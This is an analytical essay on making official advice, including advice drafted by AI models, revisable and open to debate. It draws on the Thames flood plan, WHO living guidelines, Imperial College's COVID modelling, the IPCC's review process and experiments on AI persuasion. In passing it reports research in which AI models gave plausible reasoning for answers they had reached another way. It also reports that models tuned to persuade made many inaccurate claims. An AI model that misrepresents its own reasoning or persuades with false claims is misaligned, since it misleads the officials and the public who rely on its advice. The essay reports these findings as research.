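A department's promises about how it will use an AI model are worth more if it will also change its advice when somebody shows that the advice is wrong. Revisability requires such changes to be visible, so that readers can see what the old advice was and why it no longer stands. The changes must also follow a known procedure, so that everyone understands beforehand how to ask for one and what would justify it. Without a procedure, officials can ignore new evidence against an answer they like or repeatedly reopen a question whose answer they dislike.

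### What changes when advice changes

Someone who says that advice has changed may mean that the adviser changed an input or assumption, that the adviser reached a different conclusion, or that the government made a different decision. Each can happen without the others. Under minimax regret, for example, the coastal town's adviser could raise the value of home and community from 8 million to 80 million and still recommend protection in stages. Raising the value from 3 million to 8 million changes the recommendation from the wall to stages, but a council that has already signed a contract for the wall may build it anyway. The council might also abandon the wall because it has run out of money, even though the analysis has not changed.

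Recording inputs, conclusions and decisions separately helps people judge a revision. If a recommendation changes while every listed input stays the same, residents have good reason to ask what else changed.

Revising differs from updating, which replaces the old answer without keeping a record of it. Few people mind when a weather app changes the chance of rain from 20% at breakfast to 60% at noon and doesn't keep the earlier figure. But if a council silently replaces a flood plan that residents have spent a year objecting to, the residents can't tell whether their objection succeeded or whether the new plan repeats the error they complained about.

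Revisability, a property of the advice, is different from reversibility, which is a property of the decision. A council can revise its relocation advice after it demolishes the houses, but it can't undo the demolition. It can lift a parking ban within a week even if nobody remembers where the advice for the ban came from. The harder a decision is to reverse, the more of the revision has to happen before anyone makes the decision.

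### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, has protected the city from storm tides since the early 1980s. In 2002 England's Environment Agency began planning flood defences for the rest of the century. The planners could not get reliable odds for the highest water levels, so they used adaptive pathways, sequences of measures with conditions for moving from one to the next. They published the resulting plan, Thames Estuary 2100, in 2012.

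1. Planners estimate how much change each measure can cope with. On the Thames, they judged that improving the existing barrier would be enough for a rise of about 2.3 metres. Their first estimate of the worst case, 4.2 metres, would need a barrage that shuts out the tide permanently.
2. They arrange the measures into routes. All the Thames routes began with work on existing defences, and they did not diverge until the sea had risen by more than 50 centimetres.
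3. They choose signposts, which are the things to measure. The Thames plan has ten, including sea level, the condition of the defences, how often the barrier closes and public attitudes to flood risk.
4. They set triggers, the signpost values at which somebody must start the next measure or choose between routes.
5. They keep later options open, for example by reserving land.
6. They review the plan at fixed intervals. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, it checks the signposts every five years and updates the plan every ten.

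A trigger has to leave enough time for construction. If a defence is adequate until the sea has risen by $x$, its replacement takes $L$ years, and the sea rises by $r$ a year, then work must begin when the rise reaches

$$x - rL.$$

Suppose a wall is adequate for up to 60 centimetres of sea-level rise and takes 30 years to replace. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports that the sea level in the estuary rose by an average of 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate the sea would rise about 11 centimetres during construction, so work should begin when the rise reaches 49 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year, the sea would rise 30 centimetres during construction, so work should begin at 30 centimetres. Planners who learn that the sea is rising faster therefore have to revise the level that triggers work as well as the date when they expect to reach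 it.

The agency finished its first full revision in 2023 and listed the changes in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's successor from 2050 to 2040. In 2012 the planners had favoured either upgrading the barrier or building a new one further downstream at Long Reach. A later economic review found that the options had become much closer in costs and benefits, so the agency kept all of them open. A reader can see that the planners changed an input (the economics) and a conclusion (the favoured options), and that nobody has made the decision yet.

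When projections change, the agency moves the dates by which owners must raise their walls but deliberately leaves the required heights unchanged. An owner can design a wall today without worrying that next year's projection will make it too low for that phase of the plan. People who have to build, invest or move house need some parts of the advice to stay the same.

A harder test came in August 2026, when The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 instead of 2070. Senior agency officials had told ministers that the gates were closing more often than expected. The agency says it can manage an average of at most 50 closures a year while keeping the gates reliable, and the newspaper reported that closures might reach that level by 2035. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, adds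 that construction could take up to 30 years and cost at least £20 billion, more than double earlier public estimates.

If the government decided in 2040 and the work took 30 years, a new barrier would be ready in 2070. To have one by 2060, it would need to decide by 2030, and to have one by 2050, it should have decided in 2020. Monitoring can give people a reason to revise a plan, but they still have to revise it. The agency had chosen the right signpost, since it was already counting closures, but its published guidance, last updated in December 2025, still gave 2040 for the decision and 2070 for the new defences.

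The plan also adjusts to facts more readily than to values. The agency cancelled its survey of public attitudes during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the 2021 review relied on a survey of organisations for that signpost.

Supporters of adaptive pathways say that planners don't need to state how likely each future is. This is largely true when they draw the routes, but less so when they pay to keep them open. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that until it chooses an option it will need rights to land for all of them, in an area where demand for land is very high. In the coastal town, suppose that reserving a strip of land for 3 million would let the council switch from stages to a wall if the sea rises fast. The bill under high rise would then fall from 115 million to 105 million, before the cost of the land. If $p$ is the probability of high rise,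 reserving the land lowers the expected cost when

$$10p > 3, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 0.3.$$

Even if the council doesn't write down $p$, it still has to judge whether preparing for a future in which it would need the land is worth 3 million of the residents' money.

### Living guidelines

Medical evidence can change within weeks. A living guideline is a set of recommendations that a panel revises one at a time as evidence arrives, instead of rewriting the whole document every few years. The World Health Organization published one on drugs for COVID-19 in September 2020 and published the twelfth version two years later.

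First, researchers kept searching for new randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, and added the results to a running analysis. Scientists had registered more than 2,800 trials of COVID-19 treatments by the end of 2020, so the WHO needed criteria for deciding when to reopen a recommendation. It considered whether new evidence was likely to change practice, whether there were enough trial data and whether the question mattered worldwide. A panel that included clinicians and patients then weighed benefits against harms and made each recommendation either strong or conditional. A conditional recommendation means that the right choice may differ between patients.

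*A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (2020) numbered each version, asked readers to cite the update number and the date they consulted it, and kept earlier versions as supplements. Some versions also named the evidence behind a change. Rochweg (2021), in the same guideline, attributed the fifth version to the publication of the RECOVERY and REMAP-CAP trials, which led to a strong recommendation for a class of anti-inflammatory drugs in severe cases.

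The WHO's advice on the antiviral drug remdesivir shows why a revision history is useful. In November 2020, after early results from the WHO's own SOLIDARITY trial, *Update to living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (2020) conditionally recommended against the drug for hospitalised patients. In April 2022, another *Update to living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (2022) conditionally recommended it for people with non-severe illness who were at highest risk of going to hospital. The WHO changed its advice again that September, recommending the drug for severe illness and against it for critical illness, according to Medical Xpress' *Twelfth version of living guideline issued for drugs for COVID-19* (2022).

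The versions, read in order, show the WHO making finer distinctions between patients as evidence accumulated, although someone who saw only the headlines might think it had reversed itself twice. In 2020 the panel had also stated its assumption that most patients would be reluctant to take a drug with such uncertain benefits. A patients' group could challenge that assumption about values without disputing any of the trials.

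Advice can help produce the evidence for its own revision. In March 2021 the WHO recommended against the antiparasitic drug ivermectin except in clinical trials (*Update to living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19*, 2021). Further trials reduced the uncertainty, and the WHO revised its recommendation for non-severe illness, according to *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19 (2020-2023)*.

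The WHO's threshold was a matter of judgement, but a flood planner can use a numerical trigger. Officials find a numerical trigger harder to argue their way around, but a surprise that nobody thought to measure won't set it off. Living guidelines also depend on a steady supply of results, which a town with one sea wall will never have.

### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published Report 9, a study of how measures such as closing schools might slow COVID-19. Their computer model simulated people meeting at home, at school, at work and elsewhere. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They estimated that 0.9% of infected people would die. They projected that if governments did nothing and people behaved as usual, 81% of the population would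 catch the virus and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

Anyone could roughly check the British figure. With 65 million people, the assumptions give

$$65{,}000{,}000 \times 0.81 \times 0.009 \approx 474{,}000.$$

The full simulation treated age groups separately and produced a somewhat higher number. A sceptic who believed 0.5% of infected people would die could substitute that figure and get about 263,000 deaths.

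The team's main conclusion was a revision. British planners had been considering mitigation, which slows an epidemic without stopping it. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that mitigation would still result in about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain and require eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide. They recommended suppression, measures strong enough to make the epidemic shrink. They explained that they had reached this view only in the previous few days, because experience in Italy and the UK had doubled the estimate of how many patients would need intensive care. They called suppression the only viable strategy, but this is hard to establish without weighing the ethical and economic implications, which they set aside.

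Report 9 even included numerical triggers for starting and ending restrictions. In one simulation, restrictions began when intensive-care units recorded 100 COVID-19 cases in a week and ended when the number fell to 50, which kept restrictions in force about two-thirds of the time. The government ordered a lockdown on 23 March. In April it announced five tests for easing it, none of which included a number.

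On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths in the UK might stay below 20,000. That figure assumed a lockdown, while the earlier figure of 510,000 assumed no restrictions, so the commentators who took the lower figure as a retreat were mistaken. The government had changed its policy, and the team had raised its estimate of how fast the virus spread but kept its estimate of how deadly it was. The lower figure proved far too optimistic, since the UK had recorded more than 100,000 deaths by the end of January 2021. The higher figure cannot be checked directly, because no government let the epidemic run.

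### The code

Ferguson had described the program in March as thousands of lines of undocumented code, written more than 13 years earlier to model influenza. The team released it in late April, about five weeks after the lockdown began. Programmers from Microsoft and elsewhere had first helped tidy it, so outsiders saw a reworked version of the program used for the report.

Critics complained that the program lacked proper tests and could give different results from identical settings, and some called it too unreliable to guide policy. Its defenders replied that an epidemic model includes chance events and that the team averaged many runs. This answered only part of the complaint, because a program that starts from the same random numbers should give the same result, and for a time this one didn't always do so. The fault made the program harder to check but had less effect on the averages.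 Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the released code that spring and got figures mostly within 5% of those in the report.

Eglen's check showed that the results were reproducible, but not that they were correct. In 2021 Wouter Edeling and colleagues examined the model's 940 parameters and found 19 that affected the results most. Uncertainty about those inputs grew by up to 300% in the output. Anyone who wanted to challenge the advice would have found a list of those 19 parameters in March 2020 more useful than the whole program in April.

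### Changing advice and trust

Official advice changed repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Early in 2020 the WHO advised against masks for healthy members of the public, but in June it told governments to encourage mask-wearing where the virus was spreading widely and people couldn't keep apart. Officials often fear that such reversals will make the public trust them less.

In five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans in 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found that playing down uncertainty about COVID-19 could raise support for science-based policy in the short term. But later reversals in projections could weaken that gain or even reduce trust in science. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues gave 328 British adults either a confident or an uncertain government announcement about how well a vaccine worked, followed by conflicting information. Trust fell further among those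 who had read the confident version, by a modest third of a standard deviation or so.

Both studies recorded immediate reactions to short texts, so they can't show how people respond after many revisions. They do suggest that much of the damage comes from the confidence of the original advice. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) describes how starting from a single prediction can encourage experts to appear more confident than their evidence allows. An adviser who has overstated their confidence will find it embarrassing to revise the advice and may put it off.

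### Rerunning an AI model

The 2023 revision of the Thames plan took years. An AI model can redo an analysis in minutes, so time is no longer much of a reason not to revise advice. But a rerun counts as a revision, rather than just an update, only if somebody keeps the old answer and explains the difference.

When a recommendation changes, the cause can be hard to find, because companies replace and retire their models, sometimes under the same product name. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave identical questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4, a model from OpenAI. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Those versions are now obsolete, but a council that repeats last year's question faces the same problem. If the recommendation is different this year, the cause could be new data or a new model. The council can separate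 the two by first giving the new model last year's data. If the recommendation still differs from last year's, the new data can't be the only reason.

Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question, because it usually chooses each word partly at random. Turning off the randomness may not make the answers repeatable. In 2025 researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, asked one model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the number of requests the computer was processing together slightly changed how it rounded numbers. After the researchers rewrote the software to remove this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical. A government that runs its own copy of a model could do the same, but one that rents access usually can't control the software.

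An AI model's inability to reproduce its advice word for word may matter less than it seems, since nobody expects that of a consultant either. The part worth repeating is the calculation behind the recommendation. If the model puts the costs and regrets into a spreadsheet or a short program, the council can keep that file and rerun it after the model is no longer available. If the recommendation rests on the model's own weighing of arguments, the council has no file to rerun and must check the written reasons instead.

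Selection is a more serious problem. Suppose that a model recommends relocation in one run out of five. An official who favours relocation and asks ten times has a chance of

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

of getting at least one paper that recommends it. The official can file that paper and delete the other nine. Every sentence in it came from the model, and nothing in the text would reveal the selection. Officials can guard against this by fixing the number of runs, and the rule for combining them, before they see any results.

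### When provisional figures harden

Selection is possible because AI advice is so easy to change. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) worry that advice can also become too hard to change. They argue that even a simulation everyone regards as provisional can gain authority once it enters a policy record, as later decisions refer to it and modellers eventually calibrate new models against it. They offer no data for this, but the process is easy to imagine. For example, an official might note that simulated shopkeepers disliked a draft policy, and two briefings later the note might have become "small businesses are opposed", with no mention of the simulation.

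The Thames plan is a mild example of an error that went uncorrected for a decade despite unusually good arrangements for review. The planners had projected that the estuary would lose 1,200 hectares of intertidal habitat, such as mudflats and saltmarsh, by 2105. In 2023 the agency corrected the projection to 598 hectares.

Both worries can be justified, at different times. Before an official files a piece of AI advice, producing another version takes almost no effort. Afterwards, budgets, contracts and other documents depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. A model can also make an old figure look better supported than it is by taking it from government files and repeating it in a new briefing as though it were fresh evidence.

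### A revision record

Luo and colleagues want every consequential choice in a simulation to be traceable to a named party in the official record, and they want developers to keep updating their reports on how people use it. Combined with the practice on the Thames and at the WHO, this suggests what a revision record for AI advice would have to contain:

- the question, the full instructions, the documents that the model received, its exact version and settings, and the date
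- the assumptions that could change the conclusion, including value judgements, with the name of whoever chose each one
- every run, including those that officials discarded, the rule for using them, and any spreadsheet or code
- the changes that people made to the draft before it reached the decision-makers
- the signposts, triggers and review date, who is watching them, and how an outsider can ask for a revision
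- for each revision, a number and date, the reason, who approved it, whether it altered an input, the conclusion or the decision, and a copy of the previous version
- the later decisions and documents that relied on the advice, so that a correction can reach them

A two-page briefing on parking doesn't need all of this, and a department may have to withhold confidential documents from the public version. The UK Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of where its staff use AI in policy documents, so it would struggle to list the advice that needs a record. Software can log the instructions, versions and runs automatically, but someone still has to write down the reason for each change, and a resident would learn almost nothing from "updated for accuracy".

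## Debatability

Advice is debatable when people who disagree can find, challenge and replace the assumptions that drive its conclusions. A revision record does little for someone who thinks the advice was wrong from the start. In the coastal town, a resident who opposes the wall could find that the analysis values the loss of home and community at zero, tell the council why that is too low, and enter 8 million instead. Under minimax regret, the recommendation would then change from the wall to protection in stages. The resident might still lose the vote, but everyone at the meeting would know what the disagreement was about.

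Debatable advice can exist in several versions at once, one for each side's assumptions, and the council can compare them on the same evening. This differs from revisability, where a new version replaces an old one over time.

### Transparency, explainability and appeal

Transparency means people can see how an adviser reached a conclusion. Debate usually requires it, but a fully documented model can still leave opponents with nothing to change. Suppose the town's model adds up construction costs and flood damage, and the council publishes every line of it. A family that runs a beach café objects that the wall will destroy the beach. They can read the model without finding a figure to correct, because the beach isn't in it. Somebody would have to add it, which takes skill and the council's permission.

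A result is explainable if someone can give reasons for it that other people can follow. A resident may understand that a model recommends the wall because it has the smallest maximum regret, and still reject that rule for choosing. The explanation may also misdescribe how the model reached its recommendation. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) cites research in which AI models gave a plausible chain of reasoning for answers they had reached in another way. People can debate a result without relying on the model's explanation if they can change an assumption and rerun the calculation themselves.

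Debatability applies before a decision, to assumptions that affect everyone, whereas a right of appeal usually applies afterwards and to one person's case. A homeowner might appeal against the price the council offers for a condemned house, but the tribunal is unlikely to reopen the question of whether to condemn the street.

### A dispute over the discount rate

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern advised the British government that early action on climate change would cost much less than the damage it prevented. Much of that damage lies a century or more away, so the result depends heavily on the discount rate, which converts future losses into today's money. Economists often calculate the rate as

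$$r = \delta + \eta g,$$

where $\delta$ is how much less people's welfare counts for each year that it lies in the future, $g$ is the yearly growth of consumption, and $\eta$ is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Stern set $\delta$ at 0.1%, $\eta$ at 1 and growth at 1.3%, which gives a rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, preferred values of about 1.5%, 2 and 2%, which give 5.5%. The value today of a loss of 1 million dollars in 100 years is then

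$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1.014^{100}} \approx 249{,}000 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1.055^{100}} \approx 4{,}700.$$

When Nordhaus put a discount rate close to Stern's into his own climate model, the recommended carbon price for 2015 rose about tenfold. Anyone following the argument could see that much of it was about how to weigh the interests of people who haven't been born, and could take a side on that without settling any question of climate science.

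In 2010, Andrea Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres argued that the sensitivity analysis Stern's team had offered in reply to critics didn't show that the team's conclusion was robust. Sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs to see which affect the result most. Saltelli and other colleagues later developed sensitivity auditing, which also examines the model's purpose, who built it and what they left out.

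Under its rules, an auditor looks for unstated assumptions and checks whether the mathematics is there mainly to impress, and whether modellers have understated the uncertainty of their inputs to get a neat answer. Modellers are expected to find the sensitive assumptions before their critics do. The auditor also checks whether they calculated the right thing, as well as whether their arithmetic is correct. The model without a beach could fail the first of these two checks even if it had no arithmetical errors.

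An auditor of AI-generated advice can ask the model to list its assumptions, but a long list is of little use if nobody knows which ones matter. It would be more useful to change each assumption in turn, record whether the recommendation changes, and put the assumptions that affect it at the top of the list.

### Deliberation with analysis

Planners often ask opponents to agree on the assumptions first and promise to calculate the best option afterwards. In a contested decision, the opponents may not agree on the assumptions, partly because they can guess which option each assumption will favour. *Informing Decisions in a Changing Climate* (US National Research Council, 2009) recommends a different order, called deliberation with analysis. The participants first work out what they want to achieve and which options to consider. Experts then analyse the options, and the participants use the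 results to reconsider their aims and options. Robust Decision Making is one way of doing this.

People can take part without accepting another group's assumptions. In the coastal town, council members who disagreed about the chance of a large rise in sea level could still support the same plan. However, the method is slow, and it gives considerable influence to the analysts, who decide what the model can represent. If they can't add the beach to the model by the next meeting, the café owners' concern will still be left out.

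In 2008 Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, drew a related contrast between appraisals that close down a choice, by ending in a single recommendation that seems to follow from the evidence, and those that open it up, by showing how the ranking of options depends on assumptions and values. He treated this distinction as separate from how many people take part. A citizens' jury can close down a choice if its organisers want one verdict, while a few experts can open it up by publishing the rankings that several sets of values would produce.

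In *Keep it complex* (2010), Stirling illustrated the problem with 63 peer-reviewed studies of the health and environmental risks of energy technologies. Individual studies often gave narrow ranges of uncertainty, but together they disagreed so much that a minister could have found support for very different rankings of the technologies. An adviser who relied on one good study would have given precise advice that hid the dispute.

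Governments eventually have to close down choices, because a town can't build half a wall and half a relocation scheme to satisfy both sides. Stirling's point is that it matters who does this, because if an adviser has already removed all but one option, the politicians accountable for the choice may never have made it.

An AI model can narrow debate or support it, depending on what it is asked. An official who asks "What should we do?" invites a single answer, but could instead ask for the strongest case for each option and the assumptions under which that option is best. Offices used to have a reasonable excuse for producing only one version of an analysis, because producing five took weeks.

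### Starter models from GPT-4

In a University of Pennsylvania experiment, Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) tried to make such analysis cheap enough for local governments. *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* reports their test of whether GPT-4 could supply a "starter" model for the public to criticise and revise. They chose 13 policies that American local governments consider, such as green roofs and congestion charges, and 11 criteria: cutting emissions, adapting to climate change and nine aspects of quality of life, from health to beauty. For each of the 143 combinations, they described the policy and criterion to GPT-4 and asked for a score from 1 to 10.

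They ranked the policies by a standard method called TOPSIS, which compares each policy with an imaginary one that has the best score on every criterion and another that has the worst. If $d^+$ is a policy's distance from the ideal and $d^-$ its distance from the worst case, its overall score is

$$\frac{d^-}{d^+ + d^-}.$$

A policy that was the best on everything would score 1. "Complete streets", which suit walkers and cyclists as well as drivers, scored highest at 0.782, and electric cooking at home scored lowest at 0.330.

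For comparison, members of the research group, mostly students, scored a longer list of policies on the nine quality-of-life criteria. Among the 11 policies that GPT-4 and the group both scored, they ranked the same four highest but agreed on only two of the bottom four. Programmes that rescue surplus food came fifth in the group's overall ranking and tenth in GPT-4's. Bina and colleagues call this rough agreement and conclude that GPT-4 can provide a credible starting point.

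That seems fair for the top of the list, but the comparison isn't close, because the students didn't score the two climate criteria and the group combined their scores differently. The students were also neither experts nor residents of a town that had to choose. Nobody held a public deliberation, so the experiment can't show whether a starter model improves one.

The table of scores makes it easy to find something to dispute. Bina and colleagues gave all 11 criteria equal weight, so the two climate criteria count for about 18% of the total. With these weights, electrifying the town's own vehicles ranks seventh. It would rank second if only the climate criteria counted, and ninth if only quality of life did. A resident who thinks a climate policy should be mainly about the climate can change the weights in a spreadsheet and see the new ranking.

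GPT-4 also gave reasons for its scores. It rated a ban on petrol leaf blowers 6 out of 10 for adaptation, citing cleaner air but noting that the ban did nothing directly about heat or floods. A resident could reasonably argue for a 2. Criteria are harder to challenge than scores because residents are given a finished table. For example, the table has no separate column for the effect on poorer neighbourhoods, and people who are busy arguing about scores may never ask for one.

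### Review and approval at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has organised debate over expert advice for longer and on a larger scale than almost any other body. It has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Hundreds of volunteer scientists assess the published literature in three working groups, on the physical science, the effects of climate change and how to adapt to them, and how to reduce emissions.

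Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) describes the three stages of review. Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the last. People can volunteer as expert reviewers, and the authors have to answer every comment. The 2021 physical science report drew more than 78,000 comments. Government delegates then meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists who wrote the report attend and can reject wording that the underlying chapters don't support.

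Much of this fits the definition of debatability. Statements in the summary cite the chapters they rest on, so a critic can find the evidence. Reviewers can challenge a statement, and governments can propose a replacement. Replacing an assumption inside one of the underlying models is harder, because delegates can't rerun a climate simulation during the meeting.

Researchers who study the panel think that this work gives the reports much of their political force. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the panel's core functions as creating a consensus that is both scientifically authoritative and politically legitimate. Governments that have approved a summary rarely dispute it later in the UN climate negotiations. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), which concerns a proposed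 scientific panel on drug-resistant infections, likewise recommends that those who must act on knowledge take part in producing it. The explanation is plausible, but no equivalent panel publishes without government approval, so nobody can compare how governments would treat its findings.

Approval can also close down a debate. In Berlin in April 2014, governments approving the summary on reducing emissions removed figures that grouped countries by income. Several delegations feared that the groupings would influence negotiations over who should cut emissions. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. The delegates had found a contested choice about how to present data, and they could have shown several alternatives instead of removing the figures.

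### Who takes part

Governments debate at the IPCC on behalf of their citizens, and some are much better equipped to do so than others. About 44% of the authors selected for the sixth assessment came from developing countries or economies in transition, which are home to most of the world's people. Hannah Hughes, a political scientist who studies the panel, has argued that a country's scientific and economic resources largely determine how much it can shape the reports. A large delegation can follow parallel negotiations through the night, but a single delegate can attend only one at a time.

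Only 106 of the 195 members attended the Bangkok session in March 2026. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that some countries with limited resources stayed away because the most disputed subject, the timetable for the next reports, wasn't on the provisional agenda. Delegates added it on the first afternoon. Antigua and Barbuda pointed out that many small island states would probably have spoken if they had known the timetable would be discussed.

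Delegates also disagreed about how the minutes should record their disagreements. Germany, Belgium and France wanted the minutes to be more open about who had said what. Saudi Arabia opposed counting how many speakers had taken each side, and India argued that the numbers don't matter when decisions are made by consensus. The delegates put off approving the minutes of three earlier sessions. Outsiders can't challenge a government's position if the record doesn't show who held it.

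Scientific rules also exclude people. The IPCC's *EDKS MA background material* (2026), prepared for a workshop on methods of assessment, acknowledges that the panel's reliance on peer-reviewed literature makes it hard to include Indigenous knowledge passed on by word of mouth. An Inuit hunter can register as a reviewer, but IPCC authors may have no rule for using the hunter's knowledge.

### What consensus costs

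Governments have failed since 2024 to agree on when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment. The failure in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many governments want all three reports before the second global stocktake, the UN's formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement, which ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal supporters of publishing some of them later.

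Both sides of the dispute over the IPCC's schedule have an argument about legitimacy. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty" because people there need the science to protect lives. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) gives the case against hurrying, which is that the panel chose its authors only in August 2025, leaving less than three years. A short schedule is hardest on governments with few experts, and Kenya has asked for enough time to review each report properly, without one review starting as soon as another ends.

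The Addis Ababa talks narrowed the choice to four timetables, with end dates spanning ten months, from September 2028 to July 2029. Governments had also failed to agree a budget, which threatened to stop the panel's work at the end of the year. They settled the 2027 budget on December 4, but Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that they had postponed the timetable decision again, until a meeting in Singapore in March. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that governments would have to decide before the end of 2026 for the panel to publish in time for the stocktake.

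A simple calculation shows why agreement is so difficult. Suppose that each of 195 governments has a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that none objects is

$$0.99^{195} \approx 0.14.$$

Real governments act in blocs and bargain, so the figure is only an illustration. But a rule that lets any member block a decision favours whoever benefits from delay. Here, countries that want later reports benefit every time the talks fail, whatever their reasons.

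The IPCC produced six full assessments under the same need for consensus, and the current dispute is about dates, not scientific findings. The dispute still affects the advice, because a report that misses the stocktake will be less salient, however fairly it was prepared. A town council that copied the IPCC's procedure should therefore leave out the veto. It could hear every objection, record the ones it rejected, and then vote.

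### AI as a tool and as a source

The IPCC's authors can no longer read everything relevant. Al Khourdajie reports that the panel's first assessment cited 60% of the indexed climate literature and its sixth cited around 15%, though authors may also have become more selective. According to the panel's background material, the literature doubles every five to six years.

Al Khourdajie proposes two roles for the IPCC. As a producer, it would use validated AI tools to screen papers or map a field, but not to write the synthesis. It would need rules for choosing, testing and documenting those tools. As an assessor, it would judge AI-made analyses that other researchers had published, much as it judges any other study. For this it would need authors who understand the methods well enough to criticise them, and such authors may be scarce in countries that already struggle to take part.

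Screening can settle a dispute before anyone notices, even though it looks like the safer use. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 papers are relevant and a program finds 95% of them, missing 250. If the missed papers are a random selection, the conclusions will probably hold. If 200 of them are local studies from Africa, a reviewer from Kenya has good reason to object, but only a list of rejected papers would reveal the problem. Publishing that list would let people debate the tool's omissions, which they could not do from its code alone.

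The background material also says that AI models can't reason about genuinely new situations or judge the rigour of a study, and it treats these limits as inherent in how the systems work. Such claims have aged badly, but its point about values is stronger because it doesn't depend on what models are able to do. It argues that choices about scope, emphasis and framing require human deliberation so that diverse values are represented. A better model might make those choices more skilfully, but governments would still have no reason to feel bound by choices they had not debated.

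Governments have moved slowly. In February 2025 they approved a workshop on AI and other new methods, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) records. In Bangkok a year later, Kenya, Belgium, India and Brazil called for guidelines on AI. Iraq welcomed the time AI could save, and Russia said that authors should not treat it as an authoritative source. AI was one of 12 topics in a proposed review of the panel's rules, but delegates couldn't agree on how to conduct the review and left it to future sessions. The resumed talks in December dealt only with the budget and the timetable. As of early December 2026, the panel does not appear to have adopted a comprehensive policy on AI. Adopting one would require consensus. Al Khourdajie notes that many scientists are probably already using public AI tools, each by their own rules.

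### Rival assessments

Buck and colleagues imagined four futures for the IPCC up to 2030, which differ in how far people trust AI and how much of the work it does. They published a revised version in 2026 as *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*. The scenarios are thought experiments, and Buck and colleagues don't say how likely any of them is.

| Scenario | Trust in AI | Automation | Main difficulty for the IPCC |
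|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of the agents | High | High | AI agents search and draft; human approval starts to look slow and outdated |
| Superior truth machine | High | Low | Outsiders publish rival assessments written with AI |
| Anticipatory resistance | Low | Low | Authors avoid useful tools and fall behind the literature |
| Public backlash | Low | High | Any use of AI discredits the reports |

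The rival assessments in the second scenario matter most for debatability. A campaign group or a government could give an AI model the same literature that the IPCC assesses and publish a "shadow" report with different conclusions. It could also submit the report during the review and complain afterwards that the IPCC had ignored it. Readers could then choose the version they liked.

This could improve the debate, because an outsider who suspects that the authors overlooked studies in Spanish or Chinese could check for them, a task that once took a team of researchers. Buck and colleagues suggest that each chapter team might produce an AI-written shadow version of its chapter and explain where the team's judgement differs, though they worry that this would exhaust and demoralise the authors. A rival report is most useful when it states which studies it gives different weight and why. Otherwise,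 governments would have two long documents with opposite conclusions and no way to trace the disagreement.

Restricting AI can also be unfair. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which scientists who weren't native English speakers needed 91% more time to read a paper and 51% more to write one. A ban on AI translation and writing tools would preserve that disadvantage. But the IPCC's approval process works partly because debate ends in one agreed text, and negotiators would lose that shared text if a chatbot gave every user a slightly different account of the findings.

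### When one side argues with AI

Even if everyone can challenge an assumption, the debate may be unfair when only one side has a highly persuasive AI model. The largest experiments on this suggest that the concern is justified. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, talked to a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with people who had not heard the argument.

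Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence was most effective. Combining the most persuasive methods shifted opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

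The team also used AI to check 466,769 factual claims the models made. Most were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, for instance, lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive set-up, a model made more than 20 checkable claims in a conversation, and about 30% of them were inaccurate. A person would hear six or more inaccurate claims in around ten minutes, too many for most people to check.

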